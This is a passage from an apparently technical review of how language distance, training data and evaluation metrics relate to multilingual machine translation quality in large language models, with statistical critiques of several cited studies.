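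| DeepSeek-V3.2 (chat mode) | −0.18 | −0.32 | −0.19 | 0.12 | 0.15 | −0.35 |
| NLLB-200 3.3B | −0.29 | −0.52 | −0.23 | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.43 |

The full table has 15 rows. It omits Google Translate and lists DeepSeek-V3.2 twice, once in chat mode and once in reasoning mode. With 22 pairs, a correlation must exceed about 0.42 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. Correlations with featural distance are significant in ten rows and those with syntactic distance in five. Correlations with geographic distance are significant only for the two NLLB models, and those with genetic, phonological and inventory distance are not significant in any row.

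Even the correlations that pass are imprecise. An observed value of −0.43 from 22 pairs is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.72 to −0.01. The 15 rows are also not independent evidence, because all the models translated the same sentences.

A more serious problem is that the pairs use different kinds of text. Of the ten pairs without English, six come from TED talk transcripts, three from Swiss federal administration documents, and one from a separate Korean–Chinese collection. The pairs with English come from a 2020 translation competition. Gemma 3's COMET scores are at most 0.78 on the TED pairs and at least 0.81 on all the others. Whether a pair comes from TED accounts for about 82% of the variation in Gemma 3's scores, while featural distance accounts for 14%.

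Qian and Scherrer considered language distance partly because Chinese–French scored lower than French–Italian, although models have plenty of text in all three languages. But the Chinese–French sentences are from TED talks and the French–Italian ones are from Swiss government documents, so the gap may be due to the type of text. The same problem affects their finding that pairs without English do worse. Outside TED, Gemma 3 averaged 0.86 on the pairs without English and 0.87 on the pairs with it.

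Some of the TED pairs may really be harder, since most of them join distant languages. Gemma 3 nevertheless scored 0.88 from English into Chinese and 0.90 from English into Tamil, compared with 0.87 into German. These 22 pairs don't show how much of the correlation comes from the languages and how much from the text. Testing the same sentences in every language would avoid the problem.

### Token Activation Rate

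To stand in for unpublished figures on training data, Qian and Scherrer devised a measure called Token Activation Rate (TAR). It is the share of a model's token vocabulary that appears in a sample of text in one language:

TAR = (number of different tokens in the sample) / (number of tokens in the vocabulary)

For example, 3,000 Arabic sentences contained 2,469 different tokens out of the 151,669 in Qwen3's vocabulary, a TAR of 1.63%. For a language pair, Qian and Scherrer add the two languages' rates. This sum had a correlation of 0.32 to 0.72 with COMET, and only DeepSeek-V3.2 in chat mode fell below the 5% level. TAR was a better predictor than any of the distances for nearly every model.

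They checked TAR against two models whose developers do report the languages in the training data. The rank correlation between TAR and a language's share of the data was 0.77 for Bloomz and 0.67 for EuroLLM, with ten languages each. (The shares listed for EuroLLM add up to 113.5%, so at least one of them must be wrong.) TAR therefore reflects training data to some extent, but it also depends on several other things:

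- **Script.** Languages that use the Latin alphabet can share tokens. A piece such as "tion" may be in the vocabulary because of English, but it also counts towards the TAR of French. Khmer cannot borrow tokens this way. If the vocabulary has few Khmer words, the software spells the text out with the same small set of characters or fragments, so the number of different tokens stays low.
- **Word structure.** A language with many endings and compounds can produce a greater variety of word pieces from the same number of sentences, which raises its TAR.
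- **The sample.** Text on varied subjects contains more different tokens than repetitive text. In Bloomz, Portuguese has a TAR of 4.78% and French only 2.56%, although French has more than twice as much training data. The Portuguese sample came from a different source.

A low TAR may thus mean that the model saw little text in the language, that its vocabulary is poorly suited to the script, or both. TAR's correlation with translation quality therefore does not show how much of the problem is due to a lack of training data alone.

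Qian and Scherrer also looked at reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These models wrote more when the target language had a low TAR, though the correlation was only −0.26. Reasoning helped some models and hurt others. From English into Tamil, the reasoning version of Qwen3 4B raised COMET from 0.67 to 0.78. From Arabic into Hebrew, DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning mode lowered COMET from 0.79 to 0.67.

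### Round trips through 37 languages

Guo and Sasano, in *What Determines Multilingual LLM Performance?* (March 2026), avoided the problem of mixed texts. They had six models translate 500 English news sentences into each of 37 languages and back again. They then compared the results with the originals using BERTScore, a neural measure of similarity on which a paraphrase can score well. Because both texts are in English, the target language's spelling and word forms do not directly affect the score. However, a model that left a sentence in English instead of translating it would also score highly.

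Distances from English came from URIEL+. Syntactic distance had a correlation of −0.60 to −0.72 with the round-trip scores, and the rank correlations were similar. With 37 languages, correlations beyond about ±0.32 are significant at the 5% level, and the syntactic correlations for all six models are well beyond that. The correlations for distance in word structure ranged from −0.11 to −0.39. The amount of text in Common Crawl, on a logarithmic scale, had a correlation of only 0.20 to 0.51.

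Guo and Sasano's results show that translation quality falls with syntactic distance even among languages with a lot of text. They don't show that grammar matters more than data, because the study included only languages with more than 0.1% of Common Crawl, from Bengali at 0.11% to Russian at 6%. None of these languages is truly low-resource, and a narrow range of values usually weakens a correlation. A study that added languages such as Fijian would probably find a much stronger effect of data.

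Korean, for example, has more pages in Common Crawl than Swedish or Danish, but its scores were lower than its amount of text would suggest, and its grammar is far from that of English. Guo and Sasano combined syntactic distance and amount of text into one number, and the correlation rose to between 0.70 and 0.74. They chose the weights that worked best on these same scores, so the improvement is probably somewhat exaggerated.

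### The types of distance compared

The table below shows the range of correlations across models. The round-trip column comes from Guo and Sasano, and the other three from Qian and Scherrer, who also calculated BLEU and chrF++.

| Distance | Round trip | COMET | BLEU | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | −0.72 to −0.60 | −0.59 to −0.18 | −0.64 to −0.39 | −0.58 to −0.39 |
| Featural | not tested | −0.57 to −0.35 | −0.63 to −0.28 | −0.75 to −0.62 |
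| Geographic | not tested | −0.52 to −0.06 | −0.45 to 0.01 | −0.74 to −0.42 |
| Genetic | not tested | −0.29 to −0.02 | −0.45 to −0.14 | −0.46 to −0.27 |
| Phonological | −0.39 to −0.23 | −0.03 to 0.27 | −0.22 to 0.10 | −0.04 to 0.20 |
| Inventory | −0.12 to 0.15 | −0.05 to 0.16 | −0.13 to 0.00 | −0.13 to 0.15 |

**Syntactic distance** has the most consistent support. Guo and Sasano found that it predicted round-trip quality better than any other distance they tried, and Hirak and colleagues found that it correlates with NLLB-200's chrF++ scores for translation from English. Hirak and colleagues also describe a controlled experiment by Ploeger and colleagues (2025), who trained separate translation models for eight European languages on the same content. Genetic and syntactic similarity predicted which language pairs were difficult. This result agrees with what Birch and colleagues found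 for reordering in 2008, using a very different kind of system.

The apparent strength of the relationship for a particular model depends on the score used. For DeepSeek-V3.2 in chat mode, the correlation with syntactic distance is −0.19 under COMET and −0.59 under BLEU. The BLEU result provides no evidence that the strongest models have largely overcome differences in grammar, a conclusion one might draw from COMET alone.

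Outside translation, *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* measures how similarly two single-language models represent the same sentences. Across 36 language pairs, this similarity had a correlation of −0.60 with syntactic distance, −0.45 with genetic distance and −0.39 with geographic distance. The representations were also less similar when the models had learned their languages less well, so training quality may explain part of these correlations.

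**Featural distance** has the most consistent correlations with COMET, but they are hard to interpret. Most of the URIEL features it uses concern sounds, yet neither of the distances based only on sounds predicts quality in the same data. The correlations may come from the grammatical features or from the way URIEL handles missing values. But *Information Loss in LLMs' Multilingual Translation* (2025) ranks featural distance among the less important distances for GPT-4 and Llama 2, along with phonological and inventory distance.

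**Geographic distance** seems to matter most for NLLB, and for every model under chrF++. The chrF++ result is partly an effect of Chinese writing. Gemma 3 scored 27 on chrF++ from English into Chinese and 61 into German, although the two COMET scores were about equal. Chinese is also geographically far from most of the other languages, so its low chrF++ scores make distance look more harmful. Location itself can hardly affect a text translator, so it probably stands in for shared ancestry, borrowed words, similar scripts, and the large amount of digital text in western European languages.

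**Genetic distance** correlates with quality for Hirak and colleagues but only weakly for Qian and Scherrer. One likely reason is that ten of the 22 pairs are unrelated and so all have a distance of 1, which means English–Tamil gets the same score as Korean–Chinese. Relatedness correlated better with quality for Birch and colleagues, possibly because they used a finer scale and almost only Indo-European languages. Ancestry is more useful for choosing a language to train on. In the translation test by Ng and colleagues, choosing by location lost 30% of the best achievable BLEU score, about five points more than choosing by ancestry.

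The evidence for translation does not support the common claim that **phonological distance** matters. Guo and Sasano trace the claim to a 2020 study by Lauscher and colleagues, who found that syntactic and phonological distance had the strongest effects on two older models, mBERT and XLM-R. Those models were trained in one language and tested in another on tasks such as analysing grammar and answering questions, not on translation.

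Hirak and colleagues found no correlation between translation quality and phonological distance. In Qian and Scherrer's results, 13 of the 15 correlations between phonological distance and COMET scores are positive, meaning that language pairs with less similar sound systems scored slightly better. Diandaru and colleagues found sizeable phonological correlations for the 15 languages missing from Llama 2's listed training data, but whether these were positive or negative depended on which language they measured distance from.

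The best evidence linking phonological distance to translation quality is the round-trip experiment, where four of the six correlations are significant at the 5% level. But Guo and Sasano did not control for other distances, and languages that sound unlike English tend to differ from it in grammar and ancestry too. On a reading-comprehension test in the same 37 languages, the same models' scores had correlations with phonological distance between −0.28 and 0.07. Since a text translator never processes sound, the link is more likely to be indirect.

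**Inventory distance** has no consistent relationship with translation quality in either table column or study, whatever the score.

Any single distance also discards information. *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (2026) tests how well linguistic data predict transfer, rather than translation quality, between 24 languages. URIEL's six distances together explained essentially none of the variation for languages left out of the fitting, while a model given the individual typological features explained 49%. A distance counts each difference equally, so it may obscure a feature that affects a language model much more than most others do.

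## Can translation scores be compared across languages?

Many of the correlations between distance and translation quality rely on comparing scores across target languages, but equal scores, such as 40 in Turkish and 40 in German, often don't mean equal quality. BLEU and chrF++ depend on how a language forms its words, and neural scores such as COMET depend on which languages the scoring model was trained on.

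### The same mistake in Turkish and English

The Turkish word *evlerimizden* means "from our houses". It consists of *ev* (house), *-ler* (plural), *-imiz* (our) and *-den* (from). Suppose a model writes *evlerimizde*, "in our houses", instead. Here is how that mistake scores in Turkish and in English:

| | Turkish | English |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | evlerimizden | from our houses |
| Model's output | evlerimizde | in our houses |
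| Matching words | 0 of 1 | 2 of 3 |
| chrF++ | 78 | 62 |

A score based on whole words counts the Turkish output as entirely wrong and the English one as mostly right. chrF++ scores the Turkish output higher than the English one, because that output lacks only the last letter of the reference. Both outputs would mislead a reader in the same way.

*It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it* (Bugliarello, Mielke and colleagues, 2020) concludes that BLEU scores are comparable only when the target language and the way of splitting text into units are the same. Smaller units earn more partial credit, so even the choice of splitting software can change the score.

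### Equal errors, unequal scores

*XQ-MEval* (2026) tests how scores treat translations that contain the same number of errors in different languages. Its developers took 102 English sentences from FLORES+ with their human translations into nine languages. They had GPT-4o insert serious errors, such as leaving out a phrase or leaving it in English, and native speakers rejected any insertion that didn't work as intended. An ideal score would be the same in all nine languages. These are the averages for translations with one error, all on a scale of 0 to 100 (xCOMET is a later relative of COMET that also marks where the errors are):

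| Target language | COMET | xCOMET | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 93 | 81 | 75 |
| Sinhala | 93 | 70 | 91 |
| Indonesian | 92 | 84 | 91 |
| Chinese | 90 | 83 | 74 |
| Vietnamese | 90 | 82 | 90 |
| Lao | 88 | 64 | 87 |
| German | 87 | 91 | 91 |
| Spanish | 87 | 86 | 91 |
| French | 86 | 82 | 90 |

COMET gives its three lowest scores to German, Spanish and French, the only relatives of English in the table apart from Sinhala. A study that relied on COMET could therefore miss a real decline in quality with distance. This may help explain why DeepSeek-V3.2's correlation with syntactic distance was much weaker under COMET than under BLEU. xCOMET has nearly the opposite bias. It scores Lao and Sinhala far below German, so it could make distance look harmful even if all the translations were equally good. chrF++ penalizes Chinese and Japanese, probably because each character carries more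 of the meaning, so one error affects a larger share of the text.

The gaps widen as errors accumulate. Under COMET, Sinhala translations with four errors averaged 82.8, while French translations with only two averaged 80.4.

The inserted errors may not be equally long or damaging in every language, and only one person checked the Lao, Sinhala and Vietnamese sentences. But a smaller check on real translations into German and Russian also found that translations of similar quality received different scores.

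One remedy is to rescale the scores separately for each language:

z = (score − μ) / σ

Here μ is the language's average score over translations with known numbers of errors, and σ is the standard deviation. For individual translations in all nine languages, this raised COMET's rank correlation with the known quality from 0.42 to 0.48. The improvement is modest, and the method needs a set of translations of known quality in every language.

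### Neural scores in low-resource languages

COMET is built on XLM-R, a general model trained on text in about 100 languages. Most of the detailed human ratings available for training COMET are for high-resource languages, so in other languages it has to apply what it learned from those languages. If XLM-R was trained on little or no text in the target language, COMET may hardly be able to interpret the translation.

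Fongbe, a language of Benin, is an extreme example of metrics disagreeing. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026), the small model Qwen2.5-7B came last for Fongbe on BLEU, with 0.53 out of 100, and on chrF++, with 5.3, but it had the highest COMET score of all the systems, 0.43. AfriCOMET, a version of COMET trained for African languages, helps only partly. According to *SSA-COMET* (2025), it still disagrees with human judgments in languages such as Twi. Human reference translations add to the problem because they are often of low quality, especially in low-resource languages, as *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025) notes.

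Alastruey and colleagues measured this weakness on a much larger scale. In their dataset, Met-BOUQuET, three people graded each machine-translated sentence from 1 to 5, and the team used the median grade. For each of 144 translation directions, they calculated the rank correlation between a score and the human grades, then averaged the correlations by resource level. They counted a language as high-resource if it had at least 50 million parallel sentences, and as low-resource otherwise.

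| Score | High to high | Low to high | High to low | Low to low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLASER 3 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| MetricX | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| xCOMET | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| chrF++ | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| BLEU | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

The top three scores are neural, and their correlations fall by about a quarter when only the target language is low-resource. They fall less when only the source language is. chrF++ has weaker correlations overall, but they vary less between high- and low-resource languages, so its advantage over BLEU is greatest for low-resource languages. BLASER 3 has an advantage here because it is Meta's own scorer and was trained partly on Met-BOUQuET ratings.

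These correlations are measured across sentences within one translation direction. A low value means that a score ranks those sentences unreliably, but it doesn't show whether the score is too high or too low for the language as a whole. Part of the decline may also occur because few of the translations are good, so they differ little in quality. The directions with the lowest correlations include French to Zarma and English to Plains Cree, where almost every translation was bad.

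Even between high-resource languages, automatic scores often drop too little when a single important word is wrong. One model mistranslated a Swedish sentence about cucumbers as "One of the tomatoes grew bigger". Under the rating guidelines, this translation should get a 2 out of 5, but the error barely lowered its automatic scores because the rest of the sentence was correct.

A more serious problem is that neural scores often fail to detect off-target output, meaning a translation in the wrong language, even when they have a reference in the right one. Alastruey and colleagues therefore multiplied each score by the confidence of a separate program, GlotLID, that the output was in the requested language. For translation from high-resource into low-resource languages, this raised the best correlation among reference-free scores from 0.32 to 0.47. Without such a check, a model that replaces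 a low-resource language with a better-known relative can appear to translate it well, which would tend to hide an effect of distance.

### How reliable are human and model ratings?

People can notice a wrong language or a crucial mistranslation, but they don't always agree. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compares human raters with four language models given similar instructions. The data include a public set of ratings for 14 language pairs, with up to five kinds of text per pair. The paper measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the level expected by chance, and negative for systematic disagreement. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions.

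Agreement fell below that threshold for nearly all the language pairs, both between two people and between a person and a model. Almaghout and colleagues note that the threshold may be unrealistic for such a subjective task. Agreement was very low for English to Maasai, a low-resource language of East Africa. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with people significantly better than people agreed with one another in 8 of 44 combinations of language pair and text type, and significantly worse in 20.

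Egyptian Arabic was an exception to the low agreement among human raters. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, instead of Egyptian Arabic. The raters gave these translations zero, as instructed, and their agreement (alpha) exceeded 0.90. The models had the same instruction but gave high scores because the meaning was right, so their agreement with the human raters was negative. The four models tested date from 2026 at the latest, so newer ones may do better.

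Agreement between raters also depends on the design of the rating task. Alastruey and colleagues had people rate translations in 14 directions under three sets of instructions. The average alpha was 0.80 with their new protocol, 0.57 with an older one based only on meaning, and 0.44 with a simplified form of detailed error marking. They also sent batches with unusually large disagreements back for rework, so ratings collected without such checks may agree less.

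### Round-trip translation

A round trip needs neither a reference nor a judge who knows the target language, because the judge only compares two English sentences. Burkert and colleagues checked their three model judges against three professional annotators on 300 round trips, and the average ratings correlated at 0.78. The judges' ratings are therefore a reasonably good measure of whether the returned sentence kept its meaning, but the judges don't receive the translation in between.

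The method's main weakness is that it can miss errors, because the same model translates in both directions. Besides copying the English, the model can write Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic and probably still translate that back correctly. If it wrongly uses the Turkish word for "tomato" to mean "cucumber", it may make the same confusion on the way back and restore the original. Bad grammar can also disappear, because a model can often understand a clumsy sentence and return a fluent one. This matters in practice because the models Burkert and colleagues tested were poor at recognising difficult grammatical errors. The best had a correlation of only 0.36 with the right answers, where 0 is chance.

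Round-trip scoring can also penalize correct translations. The Turkish pronoun *o* means "he", "she" or "it", so a correct translation of "She read the letter" may come back as "He read the letter". These losses depend on which distinctions English makes and the other language doesn't, so they could make structural distance look more harmful than it is, including in Guo and Sasano's round-trip results.

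Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, make the strongest case for testing models by round-trip translation. They regard copying as a flaw of older statistical systems. Their test, LiT, translates 200 English texts through chains of four languages and back into English. In a separate comparison, which used single-language round trips in seven languages, the ranking of six model versions had a correlation of 0.94 with their user ratings on the website LMArena. However, all seven languages are high-resource, and six versions of three models are a small sample.

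Skorobogat and colleagues also tried sentences chosen to expose the method's known weaknesses, such as idioms and words with several meanings. The models ranked in much the same order as before. That is reassuring for comparisons between models, but both tests used round trips, so both could miss errors that round trips hide. The chains also make it hard to compare languages. One runs from Portuguese through Quechua and Spanish to Guarani, and a low score cannot be traced to a particular step.

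Researchers could make round-trip translation more informative by checking that the intermediate text is in the intended language and by using the same independent system for every return translation. Using an independent system would prevent a model from reversing its own errors, though that system might translate from some languages better than others.

### Cross-mutual information

Bugliarello and colleagues took a different approach and measured how much the source sentence helps a model predict the translation. The calculation uses the probability that a model gives to the reference translation. A sentence with probability 1/8 carries 3 bits of surprise, because 1/8 is one half multiplied by itself three times. The average surprise over a test set is called cross-entropy and written H. Cross-mutual information, or XMI, is the difference between two cross-entropies:

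XMI(S → T) = H_LM(T) − H_MT(T | S)

The first term comes from a language model that predicts the target sentence T without the source sentence S, and the second comes from a translation model that is given S. If Finnish is hard to predict because its words have many forms, both terms should be higher, and the subtraction should cancel much of that difficulty. A higher XMI means the model gained more information from the source, which Bugliarello and colleagues interpret as easier translation.

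The researchers trained 40 separate systems to translate between English and 20 other European languages, in both directions. Every system learned from the same 190,733 sentences of European Parliament debates, so differences in the amount or subject of the training data cannot explain the results. The XMI and both cross-entropies are in bits per sentence. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

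| Direction | BLEU | H_LM | H_MT | XMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Finnish | 30.5 | 158.6 | 60.6 | 98.0 |
| Finnish to English | 38.2 | 154.2 | 62.0 | 92.1 |
| From English, average | 38.7 | 159.6 | 57.5 | 102.1 |
| Into English, average | 43.5 | 154.2 | 57.3 | 96.9 |

Translating into English appears easier than translating out of it when measured by BLEU, but harder when measured by XMI. The two measures largely agree when the target is always English, which would be expected if most of the conflict comes from comparing BLEU scores across target languages.

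None of URIEL's six distances correlated significantly with XMI. Syntactic distance came closest, with a correlation of −0.26 over the 40 directions. There was also no significant evidence that a target language with many word forms is harder to translate into. Birch and colleagues, who also used European Parliament debates, had found that the target language's vocabulary was one of the best predictors of BLEU. Part of that relationship may therefore have come from BLEU itself, although the two studies used different kinds of translation system. Among the properties of a single language, only the variety of words in the source text remained significant after correction for multiple tests, with a correlation of −0.52.

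This result does not rule out an effect of distance in general. Eighteen of the 21 languages are Indo-European, and such a narrow range makes an effect harder to detect.

XMI may also be a poor measure of ease. Given the source, the models' remaining uncertainty was almost the same in both directions, at 57.5 bits from English and 57.3 bits into it. Nearly all of the difference in XMI came from its first term, the uncertainty without a source, which was higher for the other languages than for English. So the source reduced uncertainty more when translating from English, but it did not make the correct translation easier to predict than in the other direction.

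Measures based on probability share further limits. They require access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial systems do not provide, and they assess a given reference translation instead of the one the model would write. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) cites an argument by Poelman and de Lhoneux that different measures of this kind can rank languages differently. Replacing a sentence with a paraphrase can also change the ranking.

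### Safer comparisons

The safest automatic comparison keeps the target language fixed. Researchers can have models translate the same FLORES+ sentences from many languages into English and score every output against the same references. BLEU and chrF++ treat all the source languages alike, but COMET may not, because it also takes the source sentence as input. This design can show whether models translate less well from distant languages, but not whether they translate less well into them.

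Comparing scores for two models, or two versions of one model, is fairly safe when both translate into the same target language. Comparing scores across target languages requires the same source sentences and, ideally, human ratings from people who have practised on shared examples. Even then, raters in one language may be stricter than those in another, so researchers should report how well the raters agree.

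Errors in the scores, like errors in the distances, can inflate or hide an effect of distance. For example, COMET's high scores for Sinhala could hide an effect, while xCOMET's low scores could inflate it. Researchers without human ratings can repeat their analysis with scores that have opposite biases and check for off-target output. If quality still falls with distance under each score, the scoring method is less likely to be the cause.

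## How much of the gap remains once training data is accounted for?

Languages far from English also tend to have less text online, so a correlation between distance and translation quality would not show that distance itself makes translation harder, even if both were measured perfectly. The amount of training text is a confounder, a third factor that is correlated with both distance and quality and may account for some or all of the correlation between them. Much of the overlap between distance and scarce text is historical, since English's close relatives and neighbours are the languages of western Europe, whose wealthy and highly literate populations have put a great deal of text on the web.

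The 20 languages in this example are invented. Each cell gives an average chrF++ score.

| | Much text | Little text | All ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to English | 60 (8 languages) | 40 (2 languages) | 56 |
| Far from English | 60 (2 languages) | 40 (8 languages) | 44 |

The languages close to English score 12 points higher on average than the distant ones. Within each column, though, distance makes no difference. The close languages are ahead only because eight of the ten have plenty of text, compared with two of the distant ones.

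If the eight distant languages with little text scored 30 instead of 40, distance would lower quality, but only where text was scarce. This is an interaction, which means the effect of one factor depends on the level of another.

Correlations calculated for one factor at a time cannot distinguish these cases. This limits the results of Qian and Scherrer, who correlated quality with each distance and, separately, with Token Activation Rate, their proxy for figures on training data. Researchers can separate the two influences by putting both into one regression or by training new models on equal amounts of text.

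### GPT-4 and Llama 2

*Information Loss in LLMs' Multilingual Translation* (Lin, Duan and colleagues, June 2025) took the first approach. GPT-4 translated 1,000 English sentences from an earlier release of FLORES+ into 88 languages and back, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did the same for 26 languages. Each model made five attempts at every sentence. Meta has published each language's share of Llama 2's training data, but OpenAI has not done this for GPT-4, so for that model the team used word counts from the training data of the older GPT-3.

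Their measure of distance averages seven distances, six from URIEL and one that compares the spelling of 207 basic words in English and the other language. A language in a different script from English gets the maximum of 1 on the spelling distance. The average therefore mixes grammar, ancestry, location, sounds and script.

Romance languages such as Spanish had the highest average BLEU score for GPT-4, at 54 on a scale of 0 to 100. Lin and colleagues then fitted a line that predicts BLEU from training data alone, and compared how far each family fell above or below it. Here are nine of their 13 groups:

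| Family or branch | Average BLEU | Gap to Romance | Gap after allowing for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germanic | 48 | −6 | +1 |
| Slavic | 44 | −10 | 0 |
| Afro-Asiatic | 37 | −17 | −3 |
| Other | 28 | −26 | −12 |
| Atlantic-Congo | 27 | −27 | −2 |
| Turkic | 25 | −29 | −10 |
| Sino-Tibetan | 24 | −30 | −17 |
| Niger-Congo | 16 | −38 | −14 |
| Romance | 54 | 0 | 0 |

Every gap shrinks once training data is accounted for. The Slavic gap disappears, while about a third of the Turkic gap and more than half of the Sino-Tibetan gap remain. These are the most direct figures available on how much data explains, but they are rough. The method attributes any effect shared by data and family to data alone, so the last column may understate what family contributes. The groups are also questionable. Linguists usually place the Atlantic-Congo languages within the Niger-Congo family, yet one label has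 an adjusted gap of 2 points and the other has a gap of 14.

The team's main analysis used this equation:

score = a + b₁ · distance + b₂ · data + b₃ · distance · data

The last term, the interaction, makes the effect of distance equal to b₁ + b₃ · data, so a positive b₃ means that distance does less harm as data increases. Distance and data are both on logarithmic scales and measured in standard deviations. For GPT-4's BLEU scores, b₁ was −4.8, b₂ was 7.1 and b₃ was 0.6, so a language with an average amount of data loses 4.8 points for each standard deviation of extra distance. The table below applies the equation at three levels of data. "Little" is one standard deviation below average, and "much" is one above. BERT similarity is a neural measure of whether two sentences have the same meaning, also shown out of 100.

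| Change in score per standard deviation of distance | Little data | Average data | Much data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, BLEU | −7.0 | −5.0 | −3.0 |
| GPT-4, BLEU | −5.4 | −4.8 | −4.2 |
| Llama 2, BERT similarity | −2.4 | −1.7 | −1.0 |
| GPT-4, BERT similarity | −12.2 | −6.7 | −1.2 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that plenty of training data can make up for language distance. GPT-4's BERT similarity scores fit that conclusion well, since distance hardly affects them for languages with a lot of data. But distance lowers its BLEU scores nearly as much for languages with a lot of data as for those with little, which fits the conclusion poorly. The two measures may differ because BERT similarity is already close to its maximum for languages with a lot of data. Romance languages average 96, which leaves little room for distance to show an effect.

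After the adjustment for data, GPT-4's BERT similarity was, oddly, 13 points higher for Slavic languages and 7 points higher for Turkic languages than for Romance ones. The team suggests that GPT-4 paraphrases more freely in languages close to English, but the ceiling probably explains this result too, and more simply. A straight line through the data predicts impossibly high scores for the languages with the most text, so those languages seem to fall short.

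Data cleaning may also have narrowed the measured gaps. The team discarded translations that contained added notes, repeated the English or mixed languages. This removed about 15% of GPT-4's translations and 5% of Llama 2's. If most of these failures were in distant languages with little text, the results overstate translation quality in those languages.

### Many sentences, few languages

The published results look extremely certain because the equation counts each of the 372,136 translations from GPT-4 as nearly independent evidence about distance, although the study has only 88 distances from English to compare. The equation allows for some sentences being harder than others by treating the 1,000 sentences as a random sample from all possible sentences, but it makes no such allowance for languages. For GPT-4's BLEU scores, the coefficient for distance is 140 times its standard error, where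 a ratio of 2 is usually enough for statistical significance.

More sentences make a language's average score more precise, but they give no new information about how other languages at the same distance would score. Suppose the languages' true averages scatter by about 10 BLEU points around the fitted equation because of factors it leaves out. With 88 languages, the standard error for distance would then be at least 10/√88, or about 1.1 points, compared with the published figure of 0.03. GPT-4's distance coefficient of −4.8 would still be clearly below zero, but the interaction of 0.6 could easily be due to chance. For Llama 2, with 26 languages, the standard error would be about 2 points, so its distance coefficient of −5 would be only just significant and its interaction of 2 would not be significant.

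Comparisons between language families rest on even less evidence. Chinese is the only Sino-Tibetan language among Llama 2's 26 languages, and Indonesian is the only Austronesian one. The published gap between Sino-Tibetan and Romance languages is 68 times its standard error, but it compares only Chinese with a handful of Romance languages, so it cannot show how well Llama 2 would do on Burmese or Tibetan.

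### NLLB-200 and Tower+

Hirak and colleagues looked at more languages and more factors. They began with simple rank correlations for NLLB-200's translations from English into 124 languages. The amount of web text in the target language correlated strongly and positively with chrF++. Some of the strongest negative correlations were with two properties of the target language's word order: a preference for head-final phrases and a less predictable order of subject and object. Data on several of these properties were available for only some of the languages, so the correlations come from samples of different sizes.

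They then put the main factors into one regression. They had complete information for 52 target languages and translated into each from English, Arabic, Dutch, Italian, Turkish, Ukrainian and Vietnamese, giving 364 language pairs. The factors were the source language, the amount of target-language text in GlotCC (a collection drawn from Common Crawl), whether the two languages share a script, their genetic distance, the variety of word forms in the target language, and its share of head-final phrases. For Tower+, they also included whether the model officially supports the target language.

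The coefficients below are in chrF++ points. For factors measured on a scale, they give the change per standard deviation. Each *R*² (adjusted for the number of factors) covers its own row and all the rows above it.

| Factor | NLLB-200 | *R*² so far | Tower+ | *R*² so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source language | varies | 0.07 | varies | 0.00 |
| Target officially supported | not used | – | 15.2 | 0.45 |
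| Web text in target language | 3.34 | 0.20 | 6.28 | 0.55 |
| Same script | 5.67 | 0.33 | 10.4 | 0.67 |
| Genetic distance | −1.24 | 0.34 | −0.04 | 0.67 |
| Variety of word forms | −0.67 | 0.36 | −1.97 | 0.69 |
| Head-final phrases | −2.58 | 0.40 | −3.14 | 0.71 |

For NLLB-200, genetic distance remains significant (*p* = 0.01), but it raises the explained variation by only about one percentage point, while web text and script each add 13 points. For Tower+, genetic distance is no longer significant (*p* = 0.95). Head-final word order remains significant for both models.

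These increases in *R*² depend on the order of the rows, because variation that several factors explain counts toward whichever is added first. The paper's F statistics avoid this problem because they measure what each factor adds when all the others are already included. For NLLB-200, they imply that web text accounts for about 14% of the variation that the other factors leave unexplained, script and head-final order for about 7% each, and genetic distance for less than 2%. Genetic distance is therefore a minor factor regardless of when it is added. Even the full equation leaves 60% of the variation in NLLB-200's scores unexplained.

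Language distance may still matter substantially once data is fixed, because genetic distance is a crude measure that puts all unrelated languages at a distance of 1. Vietnamese and Turkish have few relatives among widely written languages, so most of their pairs probably have that value, and the coefficient mainly reflects pairs within families such as Indo-European. Genetic distance is also measured here from the source language, not from English, so Turkish and Kazakh count as close although both are far from English.

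The equation also leaves out syntactic distance, which correlated most consistently with quality in other studies. The nearest substitute is whether the target language is head-final, which does not depend on the source language. If a mismatch between source and target caused the difficulty, translation into head-final languages should be easier from Turkish, which is head-final, than from Italian, which is not. Hirak and colleagues tested whether the effect of the target's word order depended on the source's and found nothing significant. Head-final languages therefore seem harder to translate into whatever the source, possibly because of how models generate text. Some of the effect may also come from chrF++, which gives Japanese, a head-final language, lower scores for equally good translations.

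The word-order result is less statistically secure than it looks. The 364 language pairs cover only 52 target languages, and each target language has the same word order and amount of web text in all seven of its pairs. At worst, the seven scores for each target language would be identical, and the pairs would provide only as much evidence as 52 observations. The ratio of each coefficient to its standard error would then shrink by a factor of √7, or about 2.6. For head-final order, the ratio would fall from 5.2 to 2.0 for NLLB-200 and from 5.4 to 2.1 for Tower+, about the usual threshold for significance. Web text would remain significant for both models. The correct ratios probably lie between these worst-case figures and the published ones.

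The best evidence in this study that training matters comes from a comparison of two models, separate from the regression. NLLB-200 scored higher than Tower+ on every target language outside Tower+'s official list, and Tower+ scored higher on the vast majority of languages on the list. Both models translated the same sentences into the same languages, so the languages' structure cannot explain why the ranking reversed. The likely reason is the difference in their training data, although the models also differ in design and size.

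### Related languages are not independent cases

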